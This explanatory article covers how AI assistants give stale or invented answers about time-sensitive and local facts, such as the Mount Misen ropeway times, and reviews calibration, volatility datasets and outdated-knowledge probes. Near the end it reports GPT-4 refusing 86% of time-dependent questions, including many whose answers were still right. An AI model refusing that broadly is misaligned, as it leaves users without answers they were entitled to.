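# How AI assistants should signal uncertainty about time-sensitive and local facts

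## What time-sensitive and local facts are, and what an assistant can do with them

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini about general knowledge and about practical matters, like when a shop closes, what a ticket costs, or whether something is in stock. Many of these questions concern time-sensitive facts, which are likely to change within the period in which people ask about them. Many also concern local facts, which depend on a place, often the place where the user is. A closing time is usually both. An out-of-date closing time reads like a current one, so the user cannot tell from the wording alone whether to rely on it. The designers of an assistant therefore have to decide when it should answer directly, when it should warn the user, and when it should check first.

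In 2025, a traveller named Dana Yao and her husband reportedly relied on ChatGPT when planning to watch the sunset from Mount Misen, on the island of Miyajima near Hiroshima, Japan. According to *Incident 1635* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms attributed to AI systems, ChatGPT told them that the last ropeway (cable car) down left at 17:30, but the service had already closed when they reached the summit. The entry is based on press coverage, including a BBC article, and its editors could not establish the exact date. Walking down takes about an hour and a half by the quickest official trail, and Hiroshima Prefecture warns climbers that the trails have no lighting and that they should be down by sunset.

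The time ChatGPT gave was once right. *A point-by-point guide for climbing Mount Misen from sea level*, by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, Hiroshima Prefecture and Hatsukaichi City, lists the last descent "as of March 31, 2013" at 17:30 from March to November, apart from some holidays. The operator's current page, Miyajima Ropeway's *Hours, Fares & Facilities*, lists it at 16:30. There is no evidence that ChatGPT drew on the 2013 guide, and the hours on the day of the hike are unconfirmed. Still, the most likely explanation is that the answer was stale, meaning it was once correct and no longer is. The couple's question, "when is the last ropeway down?", has one right answer on any given day, but an assistant can get it wrong in several different ways.

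### Where an answer can come from

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text. Without other help, the model gives a remembered answer, which comes only from what it learned in training. The training cutoff is the date after which the model has seen no training data. For example, Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives that model a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026, so its newest information was more than four months old on the day it was released. The earliest Anthropic will retire the model is 9 June 2027, when that information will be more than sixteen months old. Older models have even older information. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3 with data only up to August 2023.

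The cutoff is the latest date the information in an answer could have, but that information may be much older. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 has also learned from pages written in 2013, and if most of the text about Mount Misen repeats an old timetable, the model will probably repeat it too. The gap that matters to the user is the time between the date of the information behind the answer and the date of the question. If ChatGPT's 17:30 came from the 2013 timetable, the gap was about twelve years, whatever the model's cutoff. A smaller problem is that training data covers the months just before the cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about any given month for years afterwards. Anthropic therefore publishes a separate date for "reliable knowledge", although for Fable 5 the two dates are the same.

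An assistant with access to the web can work from a fetched page instead. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for relevant passages when the question is asked and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This can remove the dependence on the cutoff, but the answer can still be wrong if the page is wrong or the model misreads it. The operator's page gives the ropeway's hours as 9:00 to 16:00, and a note beside them puts the final return at 16:30. An assistant that overlooks the note would give 16:00 for the last ride down, which is wrong but wouldn't leave a visitor stranded.

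A third kind of source is a structured live feed, which a business or a maps service keeps up to date. It stores details such as opening time, closing time and current status in fixed fields, so software can read them without interpreting prose. Miyajima Ropeway publishes much the same information on a web page, *Where sky and sea become ONE*. At 7:52 on the morning of 29 July 2026, the page showed normal service and descents from 9:20 to 16:30, with the free shuttle bus suspended for an inspection. A standing timetable cannot show whether the ropeway is running on a given day, because the operator stops it in strong winds and thunderstorms and closes it for maintenance twice a year, around February and July. The ropeway can also open early. GetHiroshima's *All You Need to Know About Miyajima at New Year 2026* reports that it opened at 5:00 on New Year's Day 2026.

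The user is also a source, and often the only one for where they are and which day they mean. They may also be able to check the fact directly, for example by reading a posted timetable.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

When an assistant gives the wrong time for the last ropeway, there are four possible reasons: the model never learned the time, the time has changed, the assistant got the place wrong, or its source was wrong.

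A model may never have reliably learned the timetable of a small attraction because it appears so rarely in the training text. The model may then make up a plausible closing time. The same problem arises with anything newer than the training cutoff, such as a restaurant that opened last month. Anthropic (2026) tests for invented facts by asking its models questions on 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up, and marking each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, got more questions right than Claude Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers, which a count of right answers alone would have hidden. Both numbers can rise together because a model that declines less often attempts more questions.

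In other cases the model learned a fact correctly, but the fact later changed. ChinaTravelNews' *The first travelers misled by AI are coming home disappointed* (2026) describes a traveller who let Gemini, Google's assistant, plan a trip to Seoul. Gemini sent her to a 70-year-old restaurant serving ginseng chicken soup, giving the exact street address and advice on what to order. She found a cosmetics shop there, and its staff told her the restaurant had closed more than two years before. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that an answer can contain plenty of correct-sounding detail without indicating whether a place still exists.

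Misunderstanding which place the user means is a different kind of mistake. Japan has many ropeways, so a user who asks "when is the last ropeway down?" without naming a mountain might be in Hakone or Hakodate. If the assistant assumes the user is on Miyajima, it can quote that operator's timetable correctly and the user can still miss the last ride down.

Finally, the source itself may be wrong. The tourism site JAPAN 47 GO's *Miyajima Ropeway* listing gives the hours as 8:00 to 17:00, with a note that they change by season. An assistant that copied these hours could lead a walker to reach the top station half an hour after the last descent. The 2013 timetable gave the same hours for November, so the listing may be old. Even if it is, it counts as a wrong source because it presents outdated hours as current. The 2013 guide is not wrong, because it states its date, and an assistant that reads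 it as current has overlooked a change in the facts.

The distinction matters because each type of error needs a different fix. Training a model to decline when it lacks reliable information should reduce invented closing times. It will do much less about the Seoul restaurant, since the model may have had good information that went out of date. A search would probably have caught that closure, but searching doesn't help when the assistant looks up the wrong mountain. Users can find these errors impossible to tell apart. ChatGPT's answer of 17:30 is consistent with an outdated timetable, but a plausible guess or an inaccurate web page would have produced the same sentence.

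### What an assistant can do

An assistant can respond to a question of this kind in seven basic ways. The sample replies below all answer the ropeway question, using the operator's hours from July 2026.

| Response | Sample reply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "The last ropeway down leaves at 16:30." | Gives no sign that the time could have changed |
| Dated answer (states the date for which it holds) | "In July 2026 the last ropeway down left at 16:30." | Needs a date, which a remembered answer often lacks |
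| Hedge (warns that the answer may be wrong or out of date) | "I believe it is 16:30, but the hours change and this may be out of date." | Leaves the user to judge how serious the risk is |
| Question about place | "Which ropeway do you mean? There are several in Japan." | Costs the user a turn, and is a nuisance if the place was obvious |
| Look-up (consults a live source before answering) | "I checked the operator's page just now: normal service today, last descent 16:30." | Takes time, and depends on finding and reading the right source |
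| Referral (sends the user to a live source) | "Please check today's hours on the Miyajima Ropeway website before you go up." | Hands the work back to the user |
| Abstention (declines to give an answer) | "I don't know when the last ropeway leaves." | Withholds an answer that might have been right |

A dated answer shows the user how old the information is, which a general warning that times may change does not. If ChatGPT had told the couple that the last descent was at 17:30 as of March 2013, they could have seen that the information was twelve years old. People who see a general warning under every answer may also stop reading it.

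Several of these responses work better together. An assistant can look up a fact and give the date of the information in its answer, and a hedge is more useful with a referral, since the user then knows what to do about the doubt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the behaviour the company wants from its models, includes an example of the first combination. A user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, by ethnicity and parental education. In the approved reply, the assistant searches the web, attributes the figures to the College Board's annual report, says that they are for 2024 and adds a citation. The example is meant to discourage refusals on sensitive subjects, so its handling of dates is incidental, but a user who reads the reply in 2027 will know which year the figures cover. A later revision, on 18 August 2026, added a section called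 "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Whether an assistant should look up a fact depends on how likely its answer is to be wrong and how much harm an error could do. Looking up the boiling point of water would waste the user's time, but answering the ropeway question from memory would risk spoiling the user's evening. A wrong closing time for a café means a short wasted walk, while on Mount Misen it can mean a descent in the dark over what Hiroshima Prefecture describes as "slippery brittle rocks". An assistant can therefore reasonably give a plain answer about the café even when the same level of doubt about the ropeway would call for a look-up.

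### Confidence and how to score it

To choose among these responses, an assistant needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Confidence here means a probability of being right that the model states or that someone computes from its outputs. It is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, and this match is called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. The same must hold at every other level of confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, uses ten predictions at 0.7, where a calibrated model gets seven right and a model that gets only four right is miscalibrated.

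Researchers use three common scores, and each measures something slightly different.

- Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, the differences are 10 points and 0, and the error is 5 points.
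- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better: an answer given at 80% confidence adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

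A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies, and an assistant could not use that confidence to decide which answers to look up. Expected calibration error is also an average, so it can be low even when one group of answers has a large error. Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, which takes the worst group instead of the average, for uses where badly misplaced confidence would do serious harm.

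All of these scores depend on the questions and the date of the test. A model might give 100 answers from memory at 80% confidence and have 80 of them right on the day of its training cutoff. If 20 of those 80 facts change over the following year and none of the wrong answers becomes right, the model will get 60 right while still reporting 80% confidence. Its expected calibration error will have risen from zero to 20 points, even though the model hasn't changed. How soon that happens depends on the questions, since a ropeway's service status may change within an afternoon while its timetable may stay the same for years.

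## How often an answer changes

A question's volatility is how soon its answer is likely to change. Volatility depends on the question rather than the answer given, so "When is the last ropeway down?" is equally volatile whether the assistant replies 16:30 or 17:30. By estimating volatility, an assistant can identify remembered answers that may be out of date, even when it has no sign that a particular one is wrong.

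Lauriola (2026), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries*, calls a question time-sensitive within a given window if its set of correct answers changes during that window, and evergreen if it does not. The definition needs a window because nearly every question is time-sensitive over a long enough period, including which country is the biggest in Europe. Lauriola measures volatility by counting the different answers within the window. A designer might call a question highly volatile if its answer changed more than 52 times in the past year.

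Knowing how often an answer has changed does not tell you when it will change next. Lauriola's example is the latest iPhone, which changes about once a year. A year-old answer was still right on 8 September 2024 but wrong by 10 September, because Apple launched new models on the 9th. Lauriola therefore also records when an answer is due to expire, which people sometimes know in advance. For example, the holder of the football World Cup cannot change before the next tournament, so an assistant can safely answer without a caveat until then.

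### From two classes to twelve

The simplest scheme has two classes, stable and volatile. *PACE* (2026) describes a sales assistant that stores its answers and reuses them for similar questions. The assistant uses a list of telltale words to separate questions like "what is the warranty policy" from questions like "what discounts are available today", and by default it discards a stored volatile answer after an hour. If it treats a stable question as volatile, it only has to produce the answer again, but if it treats a volatile question as stable, it may give a customer an outdated discount. The paper therefore recommends tuning the sorting to catch nearly all volatile questions, even if it misclassifies some stable ones.

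Two classes are enough for a system whose stored answers are hours old. But a remembered answer may be months or years old, and "volatile" is then too broad, since it covers both a ticket count that holds for minutes and a bus timetable that holds for a year. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 test questions. *HalluLens* (2025) summarises its categories as answers that never change, those that change over several years and those that change within a year or less. *CRAG* (2024) sorts its 4,409 questions into four classes, with 54% static, 23% slow-changing, 13% fast-changing and 10% real-time. All but three of the 437 real-time questions are about finance, so the set is of little use for studying shops or tickets.

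*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) presents RecencyQA, a dataset that sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer first changes: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, or never. A designer can compare these classes directly with the age of an assistant's information. If the information is eleven months old, an answer in the "few months" class is probably out of date and one in the "many years" class probably isn't, although calculating an actual probability takes more work.

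### When the rate of change is not constant

Some questions move from one volatility class to another. Piryani and colleagues call a question stationary if its volatility is the same whenever someone asks it, and non-stationary if its volatility depends on the circumstances. Their example of a non-stationary question is who leads the Olympic medal table, which can change by the hour during the Games but does not change between them. A stationary question can still be highly volatile, such as one about a price that changes every day of the year.

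Opening hours change more often at some times of year than at others. A café may keep the same hours from January to November, so for most of that time a schedule that is a few months old is probably still right. In the last week of December, a schedule that is only days old may be wrong, though the usual one may be right again in January. The Miyajima ropeway's 5:00 opening on New Year's Day was one such holiday exception. If an assistant puts all opening hours in a single class, such as "a few months", its confidence will be about right for most of the year but much too high around public holidays.

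Weekly closing days are an easier problem. If a café closes on Mondays, the answer to "is the café open today?" changes every Monday, but the schedule stays the same, so an assistant that has the schedule and the date can work out the answer. Lauriola calls such regular changes recurrent. Public holidays are harder because the café's hours on those dates are often unknown, even though the dates themselves are known in advance. An assistant could at least limit its warning to those dates if it knows today's date and which country's holidays apply.

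### How RecencyQA got its labels

Piryani and colleagues started with 4,891 questions. Roughly half came from FreshQA and two other collections, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the rest. The same model then classified every question 13 times, and the most frequent class became the label. With twelve classes, 13 runs guarantee only that some class comes up at least twice. Piryani and colleagues are wrong to argue that having one more run than classes guarantees a strict majority, because a question could get one class six times, another six times and a third once.

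To classify each question as stationary or non-stationary, the researchers compared Llama's 13 labels with a vote by three other models (GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). If the labels varied, the question counted as non-stationary whatever the vote. If the labels were all the same, the question counted as stationary when the vote was "stationary", and the researchers dropped it when the vote was "non-stationary". They dropped 860 questions for this reason. Among the remaining questions, "non-stationary" therefore means only that Llama gave more than one label.

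That is a doubtful test of whether a rate of change is constant. An answer that changes exactly every nine months could get "a few months" on some runs and "a year" on others, and so be classed as non-stationary. Conversely, Llama might give "a few months" all 13 times for a café's hours while the other three models' answers accounted for holidays, and the rules would then remove the kind of question that matters here.

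Six graduate students checked 240 of the questions, with three students on each. Their majority choice matched the dataset's class 76% of the time and its stationarity label 78% of the time. Counting choices one class away as matches raised the 76% only to 81%, so most of the disagreements were by two classes or more. With each question, the students also saw a short context that Llama had written to suggest the intended class, so agreement might well be lower on the questions alone.

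### How well models assign the classes

Piryani and colleagues gave six open models the questions without any context. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best. After seeing a few worked examples, it chose the labelled class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. Getting within one class is often good enough. If an assistant's information is a year old, confusing "a few weeks" with "a month" makes no difference, but confusing "a year" with "a few years" could matter.

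Gemma's accuracy was 56.1% on stationary questions and 41.5% on non-stationary ones. Some of that drop comes from how the dataset was made, since the non-stationary questions are those on which Llama's answers conflicted, and other models would be expected to match their labels less often. Adding context about the circumstances raised Gemma's accuracy on the non-stationary questions to 49.4%. The paper concludes that context often hurts accuracy on stationary questions, but in its results, accuracy on those questions rose with context in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

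Another test, closer to the problem of holiday hours, gave Gemma the same non-stationary question in two contexts, each calling for a different class. With worked examples, Gemma was right 46.7% of the time in one context and 45.1% in the other, but right in both only 14.8% of the time. If the two results were independent, that figure would have been about 21%. Gemma seems to have often kept the same class when the circumstances changed, as an assistant would if it relied on a café's usual hours on Christmas Eve.

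These scores all measure agreement with Llama. Nobody checked the labels against a record of how often the answers had changed, so a model with better knowledge could score lower for disagreeing with them. The results also come from open models well behind the best assistants of late 2026. RecencyQA is good evidence that models can roughly rank questions by how often their answers change, but much weaker evidence about whether a label such as "a few months" is right for a particular fact.

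### Measuring change directly

The alternative is to watch for changes. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) ran web searches for 8,072 questions in five classes, saved the pages and fetched them again after one hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days. From the changes they estimated a half-life, the time in which half the pages would change, for four of the classes: 3 hours for "fast", 15 hours for "medium", 16 days for "slow" and 22 days for "timeless". For the fifth class, "real-time", they had to assume 30 seconds.

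Page changes are an unreliable measure of how often an answer changes, because a page can change while the fact on it stays the same. Even timeless facts had a measured half-life of 22 days. The researchers used a small model to classify 396 page changes, and it classified only 34.3% as changes that would have made a stored answer wrong. Some of the fastest-changing pages, such as live scoreboards, blocked the automated visits, so their changes weren't recorded. A single constant rate also fitted the data poorly, since pages change both in quick bursts and slowly over weeks.

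Counting edits to a fact has a similar weakness, because an edit might correct an error rather than record a change. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) examined a dataset that uses edit counts to separate changing facts from static ones, and found that 1,369 of its 2,495 "temporal" facts had only two edits, one more than the static facts.

Records of old web pages may help estimate how often an answer changes. The Data Science group (2026) at the University of Innsbruck, where Piryani and Jatowt work, will run a shared task on estimating this volatility at the CLEF 2027 evaluation conference, with collaborators from the Internet Archive.

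### A small classifier and GPT-4o's searches

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used only two classes, evergreen and mutable (changing), but relied on trained linguists to assign them. Its dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in each of seven languages. About 3,300 came from people using an AI chat assistant. Most of those had mutable answers, so the researchers added 1,449 evergreen questions generated by GPT-4.1 and checked by the linguists. The linguists usually treated a fact as evergreen if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years.

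The researchers used part of this data to train EG-E5, a classifier far smaller than a chat model. Its weighted F1, averaged over the seven languages, was 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.637 for random guessing. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and includes few wrong ones. The weighting accounts for class size.

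The comparison somewhat favors the classifier. EG-E5 learned the linguists' conventions from 3,487 labelled questions, while the chat models were given ten examples and a prompt with a different rule, which described mutable answers as changing over "several years or less". When the researchers retrained the classifier without FreshQA and tested it on FreshQA's English questions, it scored 0.836. Still, a model that needs little enough compute to run on every incoming question can evidently do this sorting fairly well.

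Pletenev and colleagues also put 400 of the questions, half evergreen and half mutable, to GPT-4o in May 2025 and noted when it searched the web. Its searches correlated at 0.77 with the linguists' labels and at 0.66 with EG-E5's predictions. If GPT-4o searched on about half of the questions, a correlation of 0.77 would mean that whether it searched matched the label almost nine times in ten. Its searches correlated at no more than 0.36 with measures of model uncertainty, but those measures came from other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty may have had more influence. The results suggest that OpenAI's system was already responding to volatility, or to something closely related, but they don't show how.

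EG-E5 misclassified evergreen questions as mutable twice as often as it misclassified mutable questions as evergreen. The second kind of error is more serious. Examples include "How many works has Stephen King written?" and "Where is the largest zoo located?", neither of which contains a word like "now" or "current".

### Six everyday questions

The table below shows six ordinary questions sorted by hand into RecencyQA's classes. The classifications are rough judgements, and several would differ between countries or businesses.

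| Question | Likely time until the answer changes | Is the rate steady? |
|---|---|---|
| When is the last ropeway down? | A few months or more for the timetable, a few hours for the day's service | No: storms and maintenance interrupt it |
| When does the café close? | A few months | No: a few days around public holidays |
| What does petrol cost at this station? | A day | Mostly, but faster when oil prices jump |
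| How many concert tickets are left? | An hour | No: minutes when sales open, hardly at all once the concert sells out |
| What is the museum's address? | Many years | Yes, unless the museum plans a move |
| What is the standard rate of VAT (value-added tax)? | A few years | Mostly, and governments usually announce changes in advance |

An assistant could usually answer the museum and VAT questions from memory if it knows which museum and which country the user means. It can't reliably answer the questions about the petrol price and the ticket count that way. Test sets contain few questions of that second kind. Lauriola had a model classify 1,000 questions from each of four well-known datasets, and those with continuously changing answers made up at most 1.3% of each sample.

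The ropeway question is the hard case because its wording doesn't show that the answer can change. It contains no time word and appears to ask for a line in a timetable. Lauriola points out that "average salary in HK" means today's salary, even though the phrase includes no date. Similarly, a walker on the summit who asks about the last ropeway means this evening's, which the operator may have cancelled because of wind. Someone planning a trip for next month could type the same words and need only the timetable. A word list like the one in PACE would probably mark the question as stable for both people.

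## Why a model's confidence does not show that a fact is out of date

The wording of the ropeway question does not show that its answer can change, and a model's confidence is not a much better guide. Confidence mostly reflects how firmly the model learned an answer. If hundreds of travel pages gave the same closing time for years, a model will probably learn that time firmly. If the operator then changes the time a week after the training cutoff, the model does not change, so it stays just as confident in the old time.

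### What confidence measures

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked language models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to each piece of text in its answer. Wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.765. For films and songs, a wrong answer generally had higher confidence if it appeared with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia articles. There was no such link for basketball players, whose names seldom appear alongside any city.

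Most of these wrong answers were presumably never right, so the study is only indirect evidence about outdated answers. But an outdated answer has the same advantage, because years of old pages pair it with the question and few pages, if any, give the current answer.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that in multiple-choice tests, confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 however well known the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least-known group of options to 0.03 for the best-known. Such low accuracy suggests that the tests included many well-known wrong options, but a useful measure of confidence would still have fallen along with accuracy.

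Asking a model to state its confidence does not give it newer information either. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the stated figure to an assessment that the model forms from its own answer and stores just after that answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in four models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A low figure may mean that the model learned a timetable imperfectly, but it can't show that the timetable changed later. This is consistent with the EverGreenQA study, which found a weak link between uncertainty and GPT-4o's searches.

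### Correcting confidence for age

The chance that a remembered answer is right today is the chance that it was right at the date of the information behind it, multiplied by the chance that the fact has not changed since. (This ignores the rare case in which a wrong answer later becomes right.) Well-calibrated confidence gives the first number, and an estimate of the fact's volatility can give the second.

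Suppose that facts of a certain kind last T years on average and are equally likely to change at any moment. During a short interval of length d, the chance of a change is about d/T, so the chance of no change is 1 − d/T. A gap of g years contains g/d such intervals, and the fact gets through all of them with probability (1 − d/T)^(g/d). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−g/T), where exp is the exponential function. The correction is then:

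confidence today = original confidence × exp(−g/T)

The table applies this to a model that starts with a confidence of 0.9 and has information that is 18 months old. The durations are invented.

| Average duration T (invented) | Chance that the fact still holds | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5 years | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.04 |

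Without the correction, the model would report 0.9 in all four cases.

The same formula gives the age at which an assistant should start checking a fact. If the assistant looks up every answer whose corrected confidence is below 0.8, it needs to check a fact with an average duration of five years after about seven months, and one with an average duration of two years after less than three months. Claude Fable 5's information was more than four months old when Anthropic released the model, so under this rule it would have had to check two-year facts from the day of its release.

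Other researchers express the rate of change as a half-life, as Mansoor and colleagues did for web pages. If the rate is constant, the half-life is about 0.69 times the average lifetime T, or about three and a half years for facts that last five years on average. *HALO* (2025) uses half-lives to remove facts from a database once their estimated validity falls below a set threshold.

### Where the formula fails

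The formula assumes that an answer only becomes less likely to be right as it ages, which isn't true of seasonal timetables. The ropeway's 2013 timetable put the last descent at 17:30 from March to November, so a time learned in October could be wrong in January and right again in March. For such facts, the month the user is asking about can matter more than the age of the information.

Some answers also change briefly and then change back. If a café keeps its usual hours 350 days a year and never revises them, its usual closing time has a 96% chance of being right on a random day, however old the information is. Under the formula, that chance would fall towards zero as the information ages.

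Other facts seem to become more stable with age. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, followed 11,157 pieces of content through successive versions of 107 Wikipedia articles and found that the longer a piece had stood, the less likely editors were to replace it. Much of the content was prose, so many of the replacements were probably rewordings rather than changes of fact. But the same pattern appears in any group that mixes stable and volatile facts, because the volatile ones are replaced first.

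This makes averages misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the facts in a class stay true for one year on average and the other half for nine. Using the class average of five years gives a corrected confidence of 0.67 after 18 months, but correcting each half separately and averaging the results gives 0.48.

The gap may also be longer than it appears, because it starts at the date of the information, not at the training cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates that date by finding which month's version of a text a model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) includes in a comparison the estimate for OLMo-7B, an open model that best predicted texts from early 2020 although its training data ran to early 2023. If a fact with an average duration of five years was already three years old in the training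 data, then 18 months after the cutoff the gap is four and a half years, and the corrected confidence is 0.37 instead of 0.67.

An assistant usually can't tell which of those two figures applies, because a remembered answer seldom comes with a date.

### Predicting how long a fact lasts

The formula needs a value for T. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced the task of predicting it. The paper used 322 time-dependent questions drawn from real web searches, and the answers to 157 of them (48.8%) changed between 2018 and 2021.

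One study tested two question-answering systems built on 2018 data. T5 answered from memory, and its accuracy fell from 36.0% on the 2018 answers to 17.4% on the 2021 answers. Its expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.13 to 0.26. DPR, which read passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, did no better, and its calibration error rose from 0.22 to 0.43.

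To correct the confidence, Zhang and Choi trained a small language model to estimate how long a fact would last by assigning probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. They then multiplied the original confidence by the total probability of all durations at least as long as the gap, which was three years. For example, if the model gave a 30% chance to one year, 50% to four years and 20% to ten years, they would multiply by 0.7. Like exp(−g/T), this factor estimates the chance that the fact still holds, but it does not assume a constant rate of change.

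The correction reduced T5's calibration error by 51%, to 0.13, and DPR's by 46%, to 0.24. Zhang and Choi report a reduction of 50 to 60% in their introduction, but the higher figures in their results, 56% and 60%, come from an idealised version of the correction that used perfect information about which answers had changed.

Much of the improvement came from lowering every answer's confidence. When the researchers cut confidence by the same amount for each answer, keeping the overall reduction equal, T5's error still fell to 0.18 and DPR's to 0.26. The duration estimates did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC stayed at 0.77 for T5 and rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 for DPR. To decide which answers to look up, an assistant needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones more than it needs scores that are realistic on average.

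One reason may be that the predicted durations were often far off, with an average error of about eight years. The method also doesn't account for when an answer became true. If a mayor serves four-year terms and the training data ended three years into one of them, the answer may be out of date within a year, but the method would keep confidence high for another four years. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work model facts that change at regular intervals.

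GPT-4 declined to answer 86% of the same questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed. An assistant that treats every time-dependent question as equally doubtful will withhold many answers that are still right.

### A signal inside the model

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for signs that a fact had changed. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a score for how likely the fact is to have changed since the cutoff.

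The researchers took 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Each had a dated history in Wikidata, a public database. They built 3,511 questions from these facts, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" A fact counted as changed if Wikidata's answer in April 2026 differed from its answer at the model's cutoff. They trained a separate probe for each of six models on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The main test used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the year in the question would have been a strong clue.

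The probes separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. Eleven methods based on uncertainty, consistency or truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to chance. Other researchers designed those methods to catch wrong answers of any kind, and this test doesn't measure how well they do that. It does show that they are little help in detecting whether a fact has changed.

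The test was also hard. By the researchers' counts, none of the six models answered more than about a quarter of the questions correctly. A model that is often wrong about unchanged facts will often be unsure about them too, so its uncertainty can't show which facts have changed.

More direct evidence comes from cases where a model named someone who had left the post before the cutoff. For instance, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain, when Luis Enrique held the job. A filter set to flag the most uncertain answers missed 55% of these cases, and in 31% of them the model was more certain than it was for a typical correct answer.

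Across the six models, 454 wrong answers about changed facts named someone who had left before the cutoff, compared with 396 that named whoever held the post at the cutoff. Some of the 454 may be mix-ups between years, but information already old at the cutoff seems to be about as big a problem as changes after it.

A second probe separated these old names from names that matched nobody in the recorded history, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99, although one of the models had only 18 examples of old names. If that result holds for other kinds of fact, a developer could use such a probe to tell a stale closing time from an invented one, which a user cannot do from the text alone.

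The researchers then simulated an assistant that can check only 20% of its answers. Using the probe to choose which answers to check caught 63% of the stale facts. Choosing only by how often each fact had changed before (the volatility baseline) caught 49%, and choosing by the model's uncertainty about the first piece of its answer caught 45%. Every simulated check returned the correct answer, so real searches would do less well. The 45% is surprisingly high, since this kind of measure scored close to chance in the main test. The two tests may have counted different cases, and the probe's practical lead over uncertainty may be smaller than the AUROC figures suggest.

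### What the probe can be reading

A model has no information about a change that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must rely mainly on something the model learned earlier that makes a later change likely.

The probe picks up more than how often a fact changed in the past, which is the simplest candidate for what it detects. The volatility baseline puts each fact's past rate of change into the exponential formula. On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, the baseline's AUROC was 0.709 and the probe's was 0.905. On the other 8%, the baseline cannot rank the facts, and the probe's AUROC was 0.777.

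But this baseline leaves out information a model could have learned before the cutoff, such as how long someone had been in post or when their term would end. For Llama 2, more than three and a half years passed between the cutoff and the researchers' copy of Wikidata, long enough for many elected leaders to face a vote. A baseline that included time in post and scheduled elections would be a fairer comparison and might remove much of the probe's advantage. The probe also did best on facts that appear often with dates in a large public collection of text, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the top quarter and 0.782 for the bottom quarter, which is consistent with it relying on what the model has learned about timing.

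Part of the signal may also come from training data dated after the stated cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff its developer states. Elbadry and colleagues retrained the probe without any fact whose label would change if the cutoff were up to 12 months earlier or later. On a larger set of 18 kinds of fact, AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840. However, they kept such facts in the test set, so this check doesn't rule out leakage.

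Elbadry and colleagues also compared pairs of models with different cutoffs, using facts that had changed between the two dates. In every pair, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher probe score with a probability of at least 0.975. They argue that properties of the questions cannot explain this, because both models received the same text. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, and two probes can give different scores to the same features of a question. The comparisons also used up to 985 questions, more than a fifth of the dataset, so some may have included facts used to train the probes.

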